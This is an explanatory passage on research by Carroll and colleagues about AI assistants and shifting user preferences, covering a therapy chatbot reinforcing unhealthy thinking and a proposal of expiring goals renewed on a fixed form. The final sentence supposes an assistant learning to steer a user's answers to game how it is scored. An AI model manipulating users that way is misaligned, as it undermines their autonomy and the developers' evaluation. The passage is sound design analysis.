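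Scoring the assistant by the goals Alice set at the start would avoid this, but would cause the opposite problem. If someone begins with unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that serves their initial preferences will keep reinforcing those patterns, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each rule either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it often requires the assistant to do nothing.

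They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. For the worker, a goal that expires might be good enough. The worker could tell the assistant to put the report first, and the developers could score the assistant's cards against that goal for a month before the worker renews or changes the goal. The renewal should use a fixed form, because an assistant that writes the question could learn to steer the answer.
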